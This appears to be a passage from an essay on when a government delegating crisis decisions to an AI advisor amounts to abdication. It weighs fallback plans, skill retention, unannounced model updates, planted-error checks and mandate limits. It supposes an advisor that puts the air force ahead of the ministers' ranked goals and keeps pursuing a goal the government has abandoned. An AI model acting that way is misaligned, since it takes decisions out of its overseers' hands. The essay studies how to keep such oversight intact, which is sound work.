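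The staff may have an alternative to the advisor's plan for some decisions but not others. It might have rehearsed its own plan for patrols and alert levels but have none for rerouting merchant ships. The officers could then refuse the advisor's shipping plan only by doing nothing, which may be worse. A government with no alternative has lost control of tonight's decision, as the Kaiser had, but it hasn't abdicated permanently, because it can order a second plan once the crisis is over.

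Taking the work back might mean two weeks of much poorer analysis while the officers relearned the job. A government could bear that in a quiet month, and perhaps even in this crisis. The disruption will grow if the officers get no practice. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that an AI system would otherwise do, so that they keep their skills. For the crisis staff, that could mean planning 10 of every 200 patrols by hand.

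If the government could never take the work back, it would have abdicated even if it met the other four conditions on the day it signed. It might have chosen the goal carefully and received honest reports from every captain, yet still be unable to stop the advisor from pursuing that goal after the government had abandoned it. A short commitment is different. Ulysses couldn't get free during the song, but his crew untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens.

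The ministers' endorsement may be weaker than it looks. Suppose they approved the advisor in January after reading the test results, but in April the supplier replaced the underlying model and told only the IT department. The ministers can fix this by testing the new version and deciding again, so the weakness is another matter of degree. Even a ministry that had never formally endorsed its advisor could be in control, though careless, if it had set the goal, saw the results and could switch the advisor off.

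On these facts the head of government has delegated, though she has little control over shipping and the ministers need to look at the April update. A catch rate of 10 per cent wouldn't by itself change that. The 54 flawed recommendations might be clumsy attempts to do what the ministers wanted, in which case the government has still delegated, but to a bad advisor and with poor supervision. But if they are flawed because the advisor put the air force ahead of avoiding a war, the ministers' ranking no longer governs those decisions, even though officers signed them. The officers would then be doing little more than taking the blame, and Tomašev and colleagues warn against keeping people in a process merely for that purpose.

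Several partial failures can also add up to a complete one. If the captains have stopped reporting, the rehearsed plan is out of date, and the experienced officers have retired, the government may still have the legal right to switch the advisor off, but no reason to think it should and no way to cope if it did. Ministers could guard against this by writing limits into the mandate, so that the advisor's authority lapses if, for example, the officers catch fewer than half of the planted errors or can't run the border for a week without it.
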